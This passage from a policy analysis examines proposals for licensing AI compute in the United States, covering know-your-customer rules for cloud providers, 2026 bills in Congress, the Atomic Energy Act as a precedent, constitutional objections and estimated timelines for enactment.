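The government has already tried to use IEEPA to make American cloud companies check their foreign customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for such checks in AI, modelled on rules for banks. They noted that cloud companies had no obligation to verify who was renting advanced chips. Under their proposal, providers would identify customers who used more than a set amount of computing, keep records and report those who matched a high-risk profile. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into total operations.

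Egan and Heim preferred this scheme to a ban on Chinese cloud customers because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but the government cannot recall an exported chip. They also suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own use of computing power. That would make the scheme a domestic register of large training runs.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In practice a provider would have had to check every customer to find out which were foreign. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks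 rested on an order from his first term, which he left in place.

### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to a licence for AI development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). Wilkins (2026) describes this as a permit system in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The head of the department would have full access to developers' data centres and could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improved.

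According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty". It would define superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale in 2026 might meet that definition, so the bill could ban more than its name suggests.

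Other proposals would give the government narrower powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Legisletter's *S. 2938*). A developer that released such a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. Sanders also introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop construction of new data centres until Congress legislates on AI safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that the House version would also prevent upgrades to AI data centres.

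A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, would license the auditors who review leading developers.

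These proposals regulate models, developers, auditors or construction. None appears to require a licence simply to own chips.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already requires anyone, whatever their nationality, to have a licence to acquire, possess or transfer plutonium or enriched uranium. It also requires a licence to possess or operate a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian owners, while the Energy Department oversees its own weapons sites.

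The NRC's strictest security rules depend on the total amount a licensee holds, weighted by type:

**Weighted grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)**

Uranium-235 counts only if it makes up at least 20 per cent of the uranium, and each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams. The strictest rules start at 5,000 weighted grams. A plant with 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 800 grams of plutonium would reach that level, because 3,000 + 2.5 × 800 = 5,000. A compute licence could add up different chips in a similar way, using TPP as the weight.

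Licensees must keep accounts of their material and report transfers to a national database. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect some civilian sites. The Act therefore shows that Congress can require a licence for possession and subject licensees to continuous inspection.

The comparison with nuclear licensing is less helpful on numbers. Only two private American fuel plants hold enough material to fall under the strictest rules, and the country has about 95 commercial power reactors, but thousands of data centres are large enough to need ControlAI's compute licence if they install AI chips. Chips also have far more everyday uses than plutonium, including drug research and weather forecasting, so refusing or delaying a licence would affect many harmless businesses.

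Nuclear regulators also started with the government owning all fissile material in the country, under a 1946 law. Congress allowed private possession under licence in 1954 and private ownership in 1964, so regulators had good records from the outset and gradually loosened control. A compute regulator would start with millions of chips already in private hands. It would also have to keep revising its licensing threshold, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

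Nuclear law is a better model for licensing the largest data centres than for licensing every cluster of 100 chips, because the largest data centres are few enough for inspectors to visit.

### Constitutional objections

Congress almost certainly has the power to regulate data centres, because they serve a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court even let Congress ban cannabis that people grew at home for their own use. The harder questions concern speech, property, searches and how much Congress can leave to an agency.

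A developer could argue that training a model is a step in producing speech, and might compare chips to ink. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers. Curl and Rozenshtein note in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds. The government could reply that a limit on chips applies regardless of what a model outputs, and that courts usually allow such neutral rules if they serve an important purpose. That reply is convincing for a licence based on computing power, but it would be much weaker for MIRI's proposed limits on AI research, which could stop scientists from sharing ideas.

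Owners might also demand compensation if they had to switch off their chips. The government could cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Officials had closed non-essential gold mines during the Second World War to free workers and equipment, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. The government would find it harder to justify not paying if it forced a university to move its chips to a supervised site, as MIRI proposes.

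Inspections raise a constitutional problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police examine hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object first. A compute law could avoid this problem by letting owners ask a judge to review an inspection order before they had to hand over customer records.

An adjustable threshold could also face a legal challenge, because Congress cannot give an agency unlimited power to make law. Courts have usually accepted broad delegations if Congress gives the agency a guiding principle. A statute that required the regulator to base its threshold on measured capabilities would therefore be safer than one that let it define "advanced" AI as it chose.

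### From a bill to a working licence

The AI Futures Project's reader estimates that going from a first draft to an enforceable rule would take four to six years. That includes 12 to 24 months for an agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a final version. Another reader responds that Congress can pass emergency laws within days.

Both can be right, because how fast Congress acts depends on whether there has been a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a major accounting law about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. Without a disaster, even a popular bill can stall, as the Remote Access Security Act did in the Senate.

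The next table gives rough estimates based on these cases. The faster route assumes that Congress gives the job to BIS and lets it skip the usual consultation, as BIS can for export controls.

| Stage | After a disaster, using BIS | Without a disaster, using a new agency |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | 2 to 8 months | 1 to 3 years |
| The agency hires staff and writes rules | 3 to 6 months | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
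| Owners apply and the agency decides | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Total | About 1 to 2 years | About 3 to 6.5 years |

Lawsuits could add to either total. The slower route also faces a possible veto. Democrats will have a majority in the new Congress, and some want a pause on advanced AI, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

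The delay is another reason to let the regulator adjust the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall about 1,300-fold in the four years before anyone needed a licence.
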